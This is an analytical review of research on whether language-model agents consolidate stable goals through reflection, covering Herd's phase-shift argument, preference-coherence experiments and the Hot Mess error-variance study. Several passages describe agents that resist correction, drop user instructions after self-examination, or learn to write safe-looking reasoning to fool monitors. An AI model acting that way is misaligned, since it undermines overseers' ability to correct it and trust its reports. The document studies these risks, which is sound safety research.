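The agent then has to constrain its later self. People do this when they leave their phone in another room so that they won't read it at midnight. An agent could write its priorities into a file that loads at the start of every session and add a warning against reinterpreting them. If it succeeds, its goals have reflective stability, meaning it would keep them if it examined them and could change them.

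The change can be put in terms of DragonGod's contextual agent, which gives each value a weight $w_i(c)$ that depends on the context $c$. The phase shift happens when an agent sees that its own weights move around and replaces them with constants:

$$w_i(c) \;\longrightarrow\; \bar{w}_i$$

Fixed exchange rates between the goals are enough for this, without a strict ranking, and would let the agent divide its time between paperclips and stamps. But the agent does need goals that outlast the task. The coding agent's caution and speed are ways of working, not outcomes it could accumulate without limit. So the phase shift, like a money pump that runs across sessions, assumes the agent already has a beyond-episode goal and does not explain where that goal comes from.

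A different commenter suggested a less deliberate route. As its context changes, the agent might come upon a description of itself that seems to fit, take it as what it wants to do, and pursue it from then on. The agent wouldn't have to notice that its goals compete, but the description would have to keep seeming right in later contexts.

Herd once hoped that the phase shift would make AI safer, because an agent less capable than humans might lock in the goals its developers had given it. He now doubts that this will happen without special effort, because an agent about to bind itself to its most important goal has a strong reason to check first which goal that is. It would then lock in whatever goal it found. Developers might still be able to get the agent to lock in its goals before examining them, by training it mainly to follow instructions and then instructing it to help keep its own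 alignment stable. Herd does not yet know whether that would work.

### How much of this Herd claims to know

Herd is most confident that language model agents will eventually reason about their top goals unless developers change their approach. He doubts that ordinary training will prevent this. Training on long tasks penalizes a model for switching goals halfway through, but this pressure fades once the model stops switching in training. The restraint it leaves is barely adequate, and a new situation could overcome it. The same training rewards the model for switching between subgoals and thinking hard about what the user meant. It teaches the model to keep pursuing a goal until a task ends, but does little to determine which goal.

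Developers could train against this kind of thought. The agent would then have to understand every system in the world except itself, and Herd suspects that this gap would not last. Automatic checks on an agent's written reasoning should help for a while, but he expects shortcuts and faulty implementations to weaken them. An agent that knows about the checks may also learn to write reasoning that looks safe.

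He is much less sure what an agent would conclude, and whether safeguards would hold long enough for early agents to help solve the problem. He calls his account of the phase shift cursory and says most of the dangers he describes could arise without it. By September 2025 he had found only one experimental study that directly approached his question, and it did not cover reasoning about top-level goals.

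Herd also concedes that an agent could think all this through and see no need to become more goal-directed. Doing whatever comes naturally at each moment is one way of setting priorities, and it could be perfectly rational for an agent with no lasting goals. He calls this outcome plausible but unlikely, and thinks it would not last, because some day the agent's goal of the moment will be "pursue this goal to the best of your ability", and it will realise that doing so means making the goal permanent. This reply is weaker than the rest of his argument, because a person told to do their best on a report doesn't conclude that they must devote their life to it, and a model that learned language from people will probably understand the phrase the same way.

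### Values as habits of text

Some critics doubt that capable AIs will become coherent, because of how they learn. Language models, like children, absorb a huge number of habits from other people long before they can reflect on them, and these habits remain obscure even to the agent that has them. Making the habits consistent takes self-knowledge and the power to change oneself. Most tasks require knowledge of the world instead, and an agent with limited computing power has to choose where to spend it. People who want to get things done tend to take courses and make useful contacts rather than think about their past, and some who do seek inner unity spend their whole lives on it without achieving it.

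On this view, what looks like a model's values is a set of habits of producing certain text in certain contexts. For example, the model expresses sympathy when the user is upset and talks about pivot tables when the user mentions them. Herd includes this possibility among his misgeneralizations, and says he cannot predict how a rational agent would rank so many small goals. The critics would say that the agent doesn't have to rank them.

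One reply to the critics is that a mind with tangled habits can still be coherent for long stretches. Someone multiplying two ten-digit numbers can stay on the task for twenty minutes, so perhaps a similarly organised part of the mind could control the whole. Another reply is that completing a long and varied project requires coherence, because many actions have to serve one result, and developers are trying hard to build systems that can do this. The critics can accept both points and still argue that a single run may be well organised around its task while the underlying weights keep all their conflicting habits, and that the next run may be equally well organised around something incompatible. This argument is weaker for agents with persistent memory, which joins many runs into one history.

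Steven Byrnes supports the view of models as imitators by arguing that most of their competence comes from pretraining, in which they learn to continue human text. *Foom & Doom 2* gives a partly invented example of a model attempting a difficult proof. With random weights, its chance of success is $10^{-50}$. Pretraining raises this to 0.1%, training on human or AI ratings raises it to 1%, and training on problems with checkable answers raises it to 30%. Pretraining thus supplies 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten in the total improvement. Later training mostly favours some of the behaviours that pretraining made possible. If that is right, a model's account of its own purpose is also imitation, and the context affects whether it resembles a mission statement, a confession or a manifesto.

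The numbers are guesses, and Byrnes notes that models do not always generalize as people would and that much of the text they learn from is fiction. He also expects imitation to explain less of what models do as training that rewards success by any means grows, and he thinks such training is already making models more inclined to lie and cheat. With enough of it, his reason for trusting the apparent good nature of present models would no longer hold, and the case for treating their reflections as imitation would also weaken.

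Another problem for the consolidation claim is that the same weights produce both reflection and ordinary behaviour. When the coding agent reviews a week of logs, the logs become its context and can trigger either habit, just as a live task can. Reflection is therefore not a neutral way to choose between the two habits unless reasoning makes the model less sensitive to context.

There is some evidence that reasoning settles a model's goals to a limited extent. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared models' value profiles with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning made the models 10% to 14% less responsive to prompts that invoked money, social norms or hierarchy, so most of that sensitivity remained, and it made them more responsive to risk. Reasoning also shifted the values themselves towards self-interest, security and tradition, so an agent that reasons before describing its values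 may describe different ones. The study measured these effects on single answers, and the models carried no notes from one answer to the next.

Repeated self-revision can at least produce a steady vocabulary of values. In the 54 runs of *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), models kept rewriting their own prompts. Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as stated values in at least five of the nine runs of every model. But GPT-4o kept these words through more than 100 rounds of changes that a blinded judge could not tell apart, while Gemini's self-description went through a succession of personas. Developers train most assistants to be clear, curious and honest, so the agreement may come from shared training as easily as from any aim the models had settled on.

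### Whether reflection only ratifies

The philosopher Hilary Kornblith has similar doubts about people. Someone who stops to examine a belief feels that they are screening it for errors, but Kornblith thinks that far more often than not they just become more confident in what they already believed. This leaves them "more self-satisfied, even if no more accurate, epistemic agents". Part of his explanation is confabulation, in which people infer plausible reasons for a belief and experience them as the reasons they had all along.

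Nagel's *Reflection, confabulation, and reasoning* (2024) applies this claim to chatbots. In one of her examples, the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT in 2023 to find precedents for a lawsuit, and it invented them. When he asked whether one of the cases was real, it replied that it had double-checked and that the case was in legal databases, to which it had no access. Nagel points out that once a chatbot has made a claim, the claim is part of the text it is continuing, and a supporting story is often a more probable continuation than a retraction. The same is true of a stored reflection each time the software puts it back into the context window.

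Nagel also gave GPT-4 a problem about ordering pizza for a school tournament. The correct answer is 39. When GPT-4 worked in steps, it got 39, and its later explanation matched those steps. When she made it answer in one line, it said 61. Asked to explain, it reached 41, decided that this was wrong too, and finished at 64. Reflection changed its answer but left it close to the original mistake and far from 39. She concludes that Kornblith is right about chatbots on one central point, that reflection works worst when something has already gone wrong.

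Nagel disagrees with him about cases where people reason well. Someone who has just reasoned soundly can remember the steps and report them accurately. Reflection also helps when people reason together, because stating their reasons lets others correct them, and people are much better at finding faults in other people's arguments than in their own. Groups do far better than individuals on some well-known trick problems.

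Her tests used single problems and models from 2023, which are far weaker than current ones. The later study *Illusions of reflection* (2025) still found only modest gains when eight leading models revised their work after criticising it. But neither study shows what happens when an agent reflects on its own conduct for months. For the coding agent, ratification would mean finding a good reason for each habit, which is close to what the shallow-reflection view predicts. It would also make the agent more confident, and a confident conclusion saved in a note that loads in every session could be hard to change. So Kornblith's claim weakens Herd's idea that an agent would discover it had been wrong about its goals more than it weakens his idea that a conclusion could last. An agent that has never had a settled view of its top goal has no prior belief to ratify. It would be making up an answer,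 and its most recent work might strongly affect that answer.

Nagel's good case depends on access to the original reasoning. If the coding agent's log records only that it deleted a folder, the agent has to guess why. If the log also records what the agent considered at the time, the agent has better evidence, though perhaps not of the whole cause. Her point about company suggests having the user or another model review the notes. A second copy of the same model may not help much, since it has the same habits.

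### Goals that people can read

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini see an advantage in agents that keep their beliefs, desires and plans in files of ordinary sentences. These files let an agent rewrite itself, but they also let anyone see what the agent is trying to achieve, predict its actions much as they would a person's, and change its goal by editing a sentence.

They contrast this with agents whose goals exist only in trained weights. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys was placed in a setting with many keys and few chests, where it pursued the keys as well. A language model told to open chests understands that spare keys are useless. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language model agents make a catastrophe from loss of control much less likely. They start from Carlsmith's figures, which imply a probability of about 10% if general AI is developed,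 and show how their argument might lower it to 0.05%, or to 1.9% on more cautious assumptions. The figures are illustrations, and all of them assume that the agent pursues its written goal.

The authors consider the worry that the underlying model might have aims of its own. They reply that nobody tells the model that its outputs control an agent, and that its weights do not change as the agent works, so any long-term plan would have to be in the agent's memory, where people could read it. The point about weights still holds for the kind of agent described here. The point about what the model knows does not hold for a coding agent that was trained on long sequences of actions and reads notes about its own work at the start of each session. A person reading the memory will also see a plan only if the agent writes it plainly. An undesirable habit in the weights can continue without any note,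 so the memory could look harmless.

Herd once had a similar hope. He wanted developers to leave the language model largely free of goals and supply goals through scripted prompts, so that instructions would outweigh any weak tendencies in the model. He now expects developers to train goal-directedness into the model itself, because customers want agents that finish long jobs, and he thinks an agent might eventually see the scripted goals as not its own. Still, readable notes would help if an agent did settle its goals by reasoning and recording its conclusions. A user who found "never leave a task unfinished" in the coding agent's file could delete the line before the agent had based many other conclusions on it.

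### What a real agent would have to be like

For Herd to be right about the coding agent, the agent must at some point ask what it is ultimately trying to do, during ordinary work and without a user leading it to the question. It must save the answer, and later sessions must retrieve it and mostly leave it unchanged. The answer must also outweigh a trained habit when the habit is strongest, for example when leftover files are making a test fail and the agent has a command ready to remove them. The phase shift also requires the agent to want something that continues to matter after the task is over, and to see next week's session as its own future.

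If the critics are right, the agent's view of its own purpose will keep changing with the logs it is reading, even after many rounds of review, and a new situation will still trigger whichever habit is tied to similar situations. Their view also requires that training for results has not replaced imitation as the main source of what the agent writes. Kornblith's claim applies to the agent only if its notes mainly defend what it was already doing, and become more confident without becoming a better guide to its behaviour.

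Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument depends on an edited sentence in the agent's notes changing its conduct as intended, even when training pulls the other way. Herd's argument depends on this too, because his agent changes its own conduct by writing sentences. If an agent's notes closely govern its conduct, its user could easily correct it, but it could just as easily reason its way to a new goal. If the notes have little influence, the user loses a means of control and the agent loses its means of consolidating its goals.

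## Experiments on models that reconsider their priorities and preferences

In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) studied whether developers can safely hand research over to an AI whose goals are not reflectively stable. The theoretical debate had stalled, so they proposed one concrete way such an AI could go wrong and tested language models for the two traits this failure requires. They interrupted models in the middle of a task and asked whether the plan still made sense. They also showed models a contradiction among their own preferences and asked whether the models wanted to keep it.

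### The planning stack

Lucassen and colleagues describe an agent on a long task as having a planning stack, a list of goals from its broadest aim at the top to its immediate step at the bottom. The coding agent's stack might be to help the user, make the tests pass, repair the date parser, and rewrite one line of it. If the agent then learns that somebody has published a corrected version of the parser, it should abandon the last two items and plan again from "make the tests pass". The researchers call this stepping back, and an agent that cannot do it will finish only the tasks that its first plan happens to solve.

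Their rule for when to step back is the Counterfactual Priority Change (CPC) criterion. The agent should step back when planning afresh from some level of the stack, with everything it now knows, would change what it does next:

$$\text{step back if, for some } i,\quad \mathrm{last}\big(\mathrm{Plan}(I_t,\, S_{1\ldots i})\big) \neq \mathrm{last}(S)$$

Here $S$ is the current stack, $S_{1\ldots i}$ its top $i$ items, $I_t$ the information the agent has at time $t$, and $\mathrm{Plan}$ its ability to make a plan from scratch. An agent that steps back sooner than the criterion requires wastes time working out the plan it already had, while one that steps back later has been pursuing a plan it would have dropped if it had reconsidered. Re-planning from every level before every action would be slow, so the researchers expect real agents to follow the criterion only roughly, and more closely as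 they become more capable.

The danger comes from applying the criterion to every level. Suppose the coding agent follows instructions only because it has never examined why. Checking each level of its plan lets the agent abandon a failing repair, but it could also lead the agent to check "follow the user's instructions", find that it would not choose this again, and drop it. Its behaviour could then change suddenly in the middle of an ordinary task. Lucassen and colleagues treat two conditions as risk factors, and both must hold for this to happen: the agent follows the criterion closely, and it has some high-level preference that it would give up on inspection.

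The argument is weaker for the topmost goal. In the researchers' pseudocode, the check starts by planning from the first item on the stack, so it takes that item as given. The criterion can remove "follow the user's instructions" only if the agent holds it as a means to a higher goal, such as a vague wish to be useful. Herd's account has a similar gap, because his agent normally stops asking why when it reaches the user's request.

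### Three tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In the first test, the researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 quadratic equations and told them to try factoring first and switch to the quadratic formula only if necessary. Factoring by hand often fails and the formula always works, so a model should switch at some point. GPT-4, acting as a judge, marked where each solution switched methods, and it was right 98.5% of the time on a set of artificial transcripts. The researchers then stopped each solution at regular intervals and asked the model whether it should now change its approach. A model that followed the criterion perfectly would answer "no" everywhere except at the point where it actually switched.

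GPT-4 came much closer to this pattern. Its rate of "yes" answers rose sharply just before it changed method, while GPT-3.5-turbo's curve looked almost the opposite of the ideal. When the models reasoned before answering, GPT-4 recommended a change more often at every point in the solution, while GPT-3.5-turbo recommended one less often.

This evidence is weak. The researchers tried several wordings of the question, got considerably different answers, and picked one wording arbitrarily because all the wordings passed their checks. They give no single number for how well a model fits the criterion. They say they used only equations that do not factor, but both of their printed worked examples use equations that do. In one, GPT-3.5-turbo had already found the correct roots, 13 and 3, when it recommended a different approach. A model that drops a method after it has worked is not re-planning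 well, and if the data contain many such cases, the curves are hard to interpret.

The second test was a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a player chooses repeatedly among slot machines without knowing which pays best. The three machines paid 50, 100 and 150 on average, and the researchers increased the random variation in payouts to make the problem harder. They tested GPT-3.5-turbo and three GPT-4 models under four instructions, ranging from choosing at random to following a detailed recipe for balancing exploration against reward. GPT-3.5-turbo did worst throughout, but no GPT-4 model was consistently best, and none settled reliably on the best machine. In early trials, models told to use their own judgement sometimes kept choosing the first machine because its payout looked high, until the researchers told them to try every one. GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo did better when they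 answered immediately than when they reasoned first. Lucassen and colleagues saw no obvious trend with scale on this test.

The third test bears most directly on the consolidation claim. The researchers looked for preference cycles, the pattern that makes a money pump possible, using Dominion, a card game in which players build a deck. In each trial, they drew six cards at random and asked the model which card in each pair it would rather have in a given position. When they found a cycle, they showed it to the model and asked whether to keep or remove it. They used six versions of this question, three about keeping the cycle and three about removing it, which guards against a model that tends to answer yes to anything.

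GPT-4's choices contained far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo's, averaged over 50 sets of cards. When GPT-4 saw one of its cycles, it chose to remove it every time under all six versions, while GPT-3.5-turbo did not always do so. Ignorance of the game explains little of the difference, since on pairs where one card is strictly better, GPT-4 was always right and GPT-3.5-turbo's worst result was 89 out of 100.

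GPT-4 recognised a contradiction in its own preferences and favoured removing it, which is the first step the consolidation claim requires. But nobody had GPT-4 choose among the cards again to see whether the cycle had disappeared, and its weights had not changed. Cards are also only a means of winning a game with fixed rules, so a cycle among them is a mistake in play. A model's answers might be less unanimous about a cycle among things it values for their own sake.

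Lucassen and colleagues conclude that both risk factors rose with capability between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, though they call the results very preliminary. Their two measures of preference instability gave conflicting results, because GPT-4 had fewer contradictory cycles in its preferences but was readier to disown the ones it had. They suggest that the falling number of cycles may mean more capable models are approaching a stable set of preferences that still lets people correct them. Alternatively, the models may be approaching preferences that don't allow correction, with the change showing only when very few cycles remain. Results from two models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 era cannot settle which reading is right, and neither model was asked to reason about its own top goals.

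### Fitting choices to a utility function

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for consistency on a much larger scale. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or Japan granting citizenship to a selection of AIs. They then asked 23 language models which of two events they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Because a single answer can be a fluke, they asked a model about each pair many times, in both orders, and recorded how often it chose each event.

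To turn these percentages into values they used a Thurstonian model, a statistical method that treats the value of each outcome as a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}, \qquad P(x \succ y) = \Phi(z)$$

Here $P(x \succ y)$ is the probability that the model chooses $x$ over $y$, and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. For example, if "the user's files are safe" has a mean of 1 and "the task ends ten minutes sooner" has a mean of 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose the first outcome 84% of the time.

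The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs. By default the researchers sample about 9,000 of them, fit the values, and check whether the values predict choices on held-back pairs. More accurate predictions indicate that the model's stated preferences are more coherent. In the NeurIPS version of their paper, Mazeika and colleagues report that the fitted values predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's held-back choices, against 50.3% for a simulated model that answers at random. Accuracy correlated at 0.76 with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. Cycles also became rarer with scale, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed one.

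Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires. The researchers then asked open questions, such as which painting from a certain museum a model would save from a fire, to see whether the values carried over to free text. The largest models named the outcome they valued most in over 60% of cases.

Another finding resembles Ngo's conservatism. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and measured how much the model valued those futures. Larger models were less willing to accept reversals of their strongest preferences. An agent that acted on this reluctance would resist correction by its developers, and might also resist the conclusions of its own later reflection. They caution that these results do not show present models actively resisting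 changes to their values.

### When the question changes

Critics doubt that a single set of values lies behind the models' answers, because the answers depend on how the question is posed. When two options are close, GPT-4o often picks whichever is labelled A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favours B. Mazeika and colleagues reply that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to give one letter. They average the choices over both orders of the options, so a model that always picks A is counted as choosing each outcome 50% of the time. This averaging made the fitted values predict choices much better across a wide range of models.

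The reply is reasonable, but the improved fit does not prove it. Averaging would improve the fit just as much if a model were simply biased towards one letter and the bias showed only when no stronger preference outweighed it. Real decisions also usually present the options in only one order, so the bias would still affect what an agent does.

The same researchers repeated their questions in seven languages, with typos, with relabeled options, with reworded instructions, and in the middle of long software engineering logs. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the fitted values correlated strongly across all these versions. This is good evidence of a kind of coherence across situations, but none of the changes gave the models a reason to answer differently.

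Changes that clarified the meaning had larger effects. From the fitted values, the researchers had calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. When a critic reran part of this work with the published code, but stated in each option that the people in the other option would die, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities became much weaker. The critic argued that the original question reads like a choice between two pieces of news, so a model may be comparing what each implies about the world. The lead author replied that the team had intended the question to work this way, but agreed that a model does not have one utility function for all purposes. The values depend on how much computation the model can use on a question, and letting it reason before answering brought the exchange rates between lives much closer to one to one.

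A later paper, *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), also reports large and statistically significant contradictions in models' preference judgments, which vary with the model and with how a question is asked. The researchers note that people are inconsistent too, so a designer who replaces human judges with a model should ask whether the model is more inconsistent than the judges.

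*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compares the values that models express in short answers to everyday dilemmas with those they express in longer answers containing five or ten arguments. How well the two matched depended on the number of arguments, and models with alignment training matched better than their base versions. This is relevant to reflection because an agent's note about its own conduct is a long answer, while its decision to delete a folder is a short one. If the number of arguments can alter the values a model expresses, the length of a note might too.

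Ajayi and colleagues started from the list of outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used and strengthened one feature step by step to make "ladders" of outcomes. When a model compared two steps of the same ladder directly, it picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. When it compared each step with an outside statement, its choices respected the order of the steps in only 59.5% of cases. The models could rank the steps, but they didn't apply that ranking reliably in other comparisons. A model's choices can therefore fit a fixed list of pairs well and still be quite inconsistent on pairs just outside it.

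### Whether reasoning makes preferences more consistent

Ajayi and colleagues found that reasoning produced gains of 17 to 33 percentage points in the GPT-5.4 models, but smaller gains or a loss in the other families they tested with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 rose from 76.0% to 80.1% and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super from 71.9% to 74.0%, while the Chinese model GLM-4.5 fell from 79.5% to 70.7%.

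Some of the gain may come from decisiveness. A model that always chooses a statement, from its weakest version to its strongest, passes the test without responding to the improvement. Opus 4.6 has the highest score and the flattest curves. In every GPT-5.4 model, reasoning raised the score but lowered the share of cases with a statistically clear upward trend. In the mid-sized model, that share fell from 82.3% to 70.0%.

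The researchers argue that reasoning brings out structure a model already has rather than creating it, mainly because reasoning helped least on the topics where models were least consistent. In the full-sized GPT-5.4, it raised consistency from 56% to 90% on questions about life and species, but only from 7% to 10% on religion. The first result comes from four ladders and the second from only one, which is very little evidence. The pattern also reverses across models, as the smallest GPT-5.4 model was the least consistent and gained the most.

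They suspect that models are inconsistent about religion and personal freedom because the people who wrote the training text disagree about these topics. If they are right, the coding agent's conflict between caution and speed may have a similar origin. Thinking longer would then sharpen the agent's views where they already agree but leave this conflict much as it was, which would count against the consolidation claim.

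*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) gives a less favourable picture of reasoning. The researchers estimated how strongly an option's position influenced the choices of four small models, where zero means no influence. When the models explained their reasoning before choosing, the bias grew in three of them, rising from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1. In the fourth, Qwen 3, it changed direction, from 0.31 to −1.14. Reasoning also generally made choices more deterministic, but not less dependent on position. The researchers suggest that the written reasoning may be rationalising the bias, similar to what Nagel saw in GPT-4's explanations. These models have only eight or nine billion weights, and the result may not hold for larger models trained to reason at length.

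### Coherence that came before reflection

In all these experiments, the models had their preferences before anyone asked them to reconsider, and nothing carried over from one question to the next. Any consistency the researchers found was in the weights. The claim that reflection consolidates an agent's goals is about change over time, so a model whose values predict 92% of its choices at the start provides no evidence for it.

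The evidence suggests that the consistency comes from training. Ajayi and colleagues included a version of GLM-4.5 that had only been through pretraining, and its choices followed the order of the ladders in 10.1% of cases, against 79.5% for the finished model without reasoning. They had to score the two versions by different methods, so the true gap may be smaller. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), an economics paper, cites work showing that models depart less from rational choice with each generation, and that training greatly improved models that had failed to apply Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Mazeika and colleagues deliberately changed a small Llama model's stated preferences by training it on the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. These results fit the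 outside pressure that Grace described better than they fit self-repair.

These results could still support the consolidation claim. If an agent starts with fairly coherent preferences, its notes can settle on them. GPT-4 also said every time that it wanted to remove its preference cycles, which suggests that a model will choose consistency when someone points out a contradiction. But for reflection to have this effect, the agent would have to notice the contradiction itself, and its revised preferences would have to change its behaviour.

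Stated choices are least informative about that second requirement. The museum question is the closest *Utility Engineering* comes to testing action, and even there the largest models departed from their own fitted values in up to 40% of cases. The scenario was also hypothetical, which a model can easily tell. The lead author holds that what a language model says is effectively what it does. This is fair for a chatbot that gives advice, but a coding agent acts by running commands, usually in the middle of a long log and without two labelled options to choose from. The researchers did put their questions into software engineering logs, and the answers barely changed, but they did not check whether the model's code served its stated values.

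Lucassen and colleagues' first test, which used quadratic equations, is an exception because it compared what a model said about changing course with when it changed course. GPT-4's statements roughly matched its behavior, but GPT-3.5-turbo's did not. The choice was between two ways of solving an equation, and it mattered only until the solution ended.

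## Measurements of whether errors are consistent across runs

A model's mistakes can also show whether it has a settled aim. An AI pursuing a goal its developers did not intend should go wrong in much the same way each time it gets the same task, while an AI with a jumble of habits should fail differently from run to run. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran models on each task at least thirty times and measured how much their failures varied.

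The study tests the hot mess theory, which one of its authors, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, proposed in 2023. He doubted the common picture in writing on AI risk of a superintelligence that pursues one misguided goal with perfect consistency, because clever people and large organisations often undermine themselves. He asked acquaintances who didn't know his hypothesis to rank 60 entities, including animals, famous people, institutions and machine learning models. Five people ranked them by intelligence and six others by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. He concluded that a failing AI is more likely to cause something like an industrial accident than to carry out a plan of its own.

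The survey is weak evidence. It had few raters, who came from similar academic backgrounds and disagreed strongly about coherence. They also had to judge several things at once, including how well a single fixed utility function would explain the entity's behaviour and whether the entity undermines itself. Such a function explains a thermostat's behaviour better than Google's, but a person with many complicated aims may still not undermine themselves. The 2026 study uses a measurement instead of these opinions.

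### Splitting an error into bias and variance

The method comes from statistics. Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how far its individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from the scatter:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Error}}$$

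For a multiple-choice question, one way to compute this is the Brier score. Let $y$ be a list with 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, $f$ the model's answer on one run written in the same form, and $\bar f$ the average of its answers over many runs. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y-f\rVert^2 \;=\; \lVert y-\bar f\rVert^2 \;+\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \bar f-f\rVert^2$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over runs. Suppose a question has four options and the correct one is A. A model that always answers B differs from the correct list by 1 in two places, so its error is 2, and none of that is scatter. A model that guesses uniformly has an error of 2 in three runs out of four, which averages 1.5. Its average answer gives 0.25 to each option, so its squared bias is $0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$, exactly half of the error.

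| Behaviour on the question | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same wrong answer | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Guesses uniformly | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Reports 25% for every option, every time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Right 99% of the time, otherwise always answers B | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 0.99 |

The model that is right 99% of the time has almost the highest possible error-incoherence, although it makes the same mistake whenever it is wrong. In general, a model that picks one fixed wrong answer with probability $p$ has an error-incoherence of $1-p$. If training cuts its failures from 20% to 1%, the score rises from 0.8 to 0.99, even though the failures are no more varied than before. If the coding agent deleted the only copy of somebody's work in 1% of runs, it would do so about a hundred times over 10,000 runs, and we could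 not tell from the score of 0.99 whether these were slips or a purpose that it rarely acted on.

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. The Hot Mess paper's measure counts this model as extremely incoherent, and RobertM asks why that should reassure anyone that it won't pursue goals against human interests. The measure also counts a broken model as perfectly coherent if it gives the same output to every question.

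The method also requires tasks that have a right answer. The best way to play rock-paper-scissors is to choose moves unpredictably, and a commenter on the critique pointed out that the measure would count this as noise.

### The tasks

In the summer of 2025, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and the Qwen3 family from Alibaba. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

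Two of the tests were the multiple-choice exams MMLU and GPQA. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer by searching the web. The researchers drew thirty answers to each question, three with each of ten different sets of example questions placed before it, so the variance they measured includes the effect of the examples as well as chance. They asked the frontier models for the probability of each option as well as for a single letter. Probabilities can reflect a model's uncertainty, which can lower its error-incoherence, as the table's third row illustrates. Both formats gave the same pattern.

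SWE-bench tests whether an agent can fix real software bugs. The researchers ran its 500 verified tasks thirty times, with a limit of 250 messages and one hour per task, and recorded which automatic checks on the code passed in each run. If the agent passes a check in a share $q$ of its runs, the error-incoherence for that check is $q$. The same formula applies to the coding agent that asked before deleting in six runs out of ten and deleted without asking in the other four. If asking was right, its error is 0.4, its variance 0.24 and its error-incoherence 0.6.

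The researchers also asked models safety questions, such as whether they would accept being shut down or having their goals changed. Finally, they trained small networks to imitate a simple optimizer. To check how many samples they needed, they drew 100 answers per question from o3-mini on GPQA. The averages settled after around 30 samples, although the estimate for a single question may still be unreliable.

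### Longer reasoning

Error-incoherence rose with longer reasoning or more actions on every task and for every model. Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding, and RobertM does not dispute it.

The safety questions come closest to asking a model about its own aims. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it switched between answer A and answer B on almost every sample. They chose this question because its variance was among the highest. They also removed the answer options from the safety questions and measured how much the models' free-text replies differed in meaning. The replies varied more as the reasoning got longer, with a few exceptions. Free-text replies have no agreed right answer, so the researchers could measure how much they varied but not how much of the error came from that variation.

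One commenter on RobertM's post thought the main finding was trivial, because models make more mistakes on harder tasks and nobody expects them to become more consistently misaligned there. But bias includes any repeated mistake, even a misremembered fact. When a model makes the same kind of mistake more often, its error-incoherence falls, as the formula $1-p$ shows. Accuracy was lower on the questions that needed long reasoning, yet error-incoherence was higher, so the errors there must have been spread over several wrong answers or over many questions that the model sometimes got right.

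The reason they were spread differently is less clear. Hard questions take longer to think about, so difficulty might explain both the length and the spread. To control for difficulty, the researchers split each question's runs at the median length. The longer half had about the same accuracy as the shorter half but much higher error-incoherence. The same was true of SWE-bench runs with more actions.

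A critic argues that this leaves the cause open. On many questions, a short chain of reasoning can plausibly support only one or two of the answers, while a long one can support nearly any of them. Answers from long runs would then vary more because of how the questions are built, whatever model was answering. A run may also get long because the model has already made a mistake and is trying to recover.

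The experiment with reasoning budgets supports these doubts. The researchers raised the budget, which sets how much a model may think before it answers, from low to high for the OpenAI models and from about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens for Sonnet 4. Larger budgets improved the results on GPQA and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. If length itself caused error-incoherence, larger budgets should have increased it. Error-incoherence rose much more in naturally long runs than it fell with larger budgets, so long runs seem to be mostly a sign that the model is having trouble.

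The researchers suspect that larger budgets help models notice and correct their errors. To test this, they counted how often the word "Wait" appeared in the Qwen3 models' reasoning. The count had no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA, and on MMLU more frequent use of "Wait" was associated with higher error-incoherence. This is a crude measure, but the results don't suggest that a model becomes more consistent just by stopping often to reconsider.

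### Larger models

The effect of model size on error-incoherence depends on the experiment. The researchers sorted questions into groups by how long Qwen3's 32-billion-parameter model reasoned about them, then compared models of different sizes. Larger models had lower error-incoherence on the easy groups. On the hardest group, it tended to be higher for larger models, because bias fell with size about as fast as on the other groups while variance fell much more slowly. Google's Gemma 3 models showed the same pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not on MMLU's hardest questions.

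RobertM reads the same results differently. For Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell as the models got larger on four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest, and the increases for Qwen3 look like noise. RobertM's post first claimed that coherence increased with size in almost every experiment, but RobertM corrected it after a commenter objected that several of the comparisons showed no clear trend.

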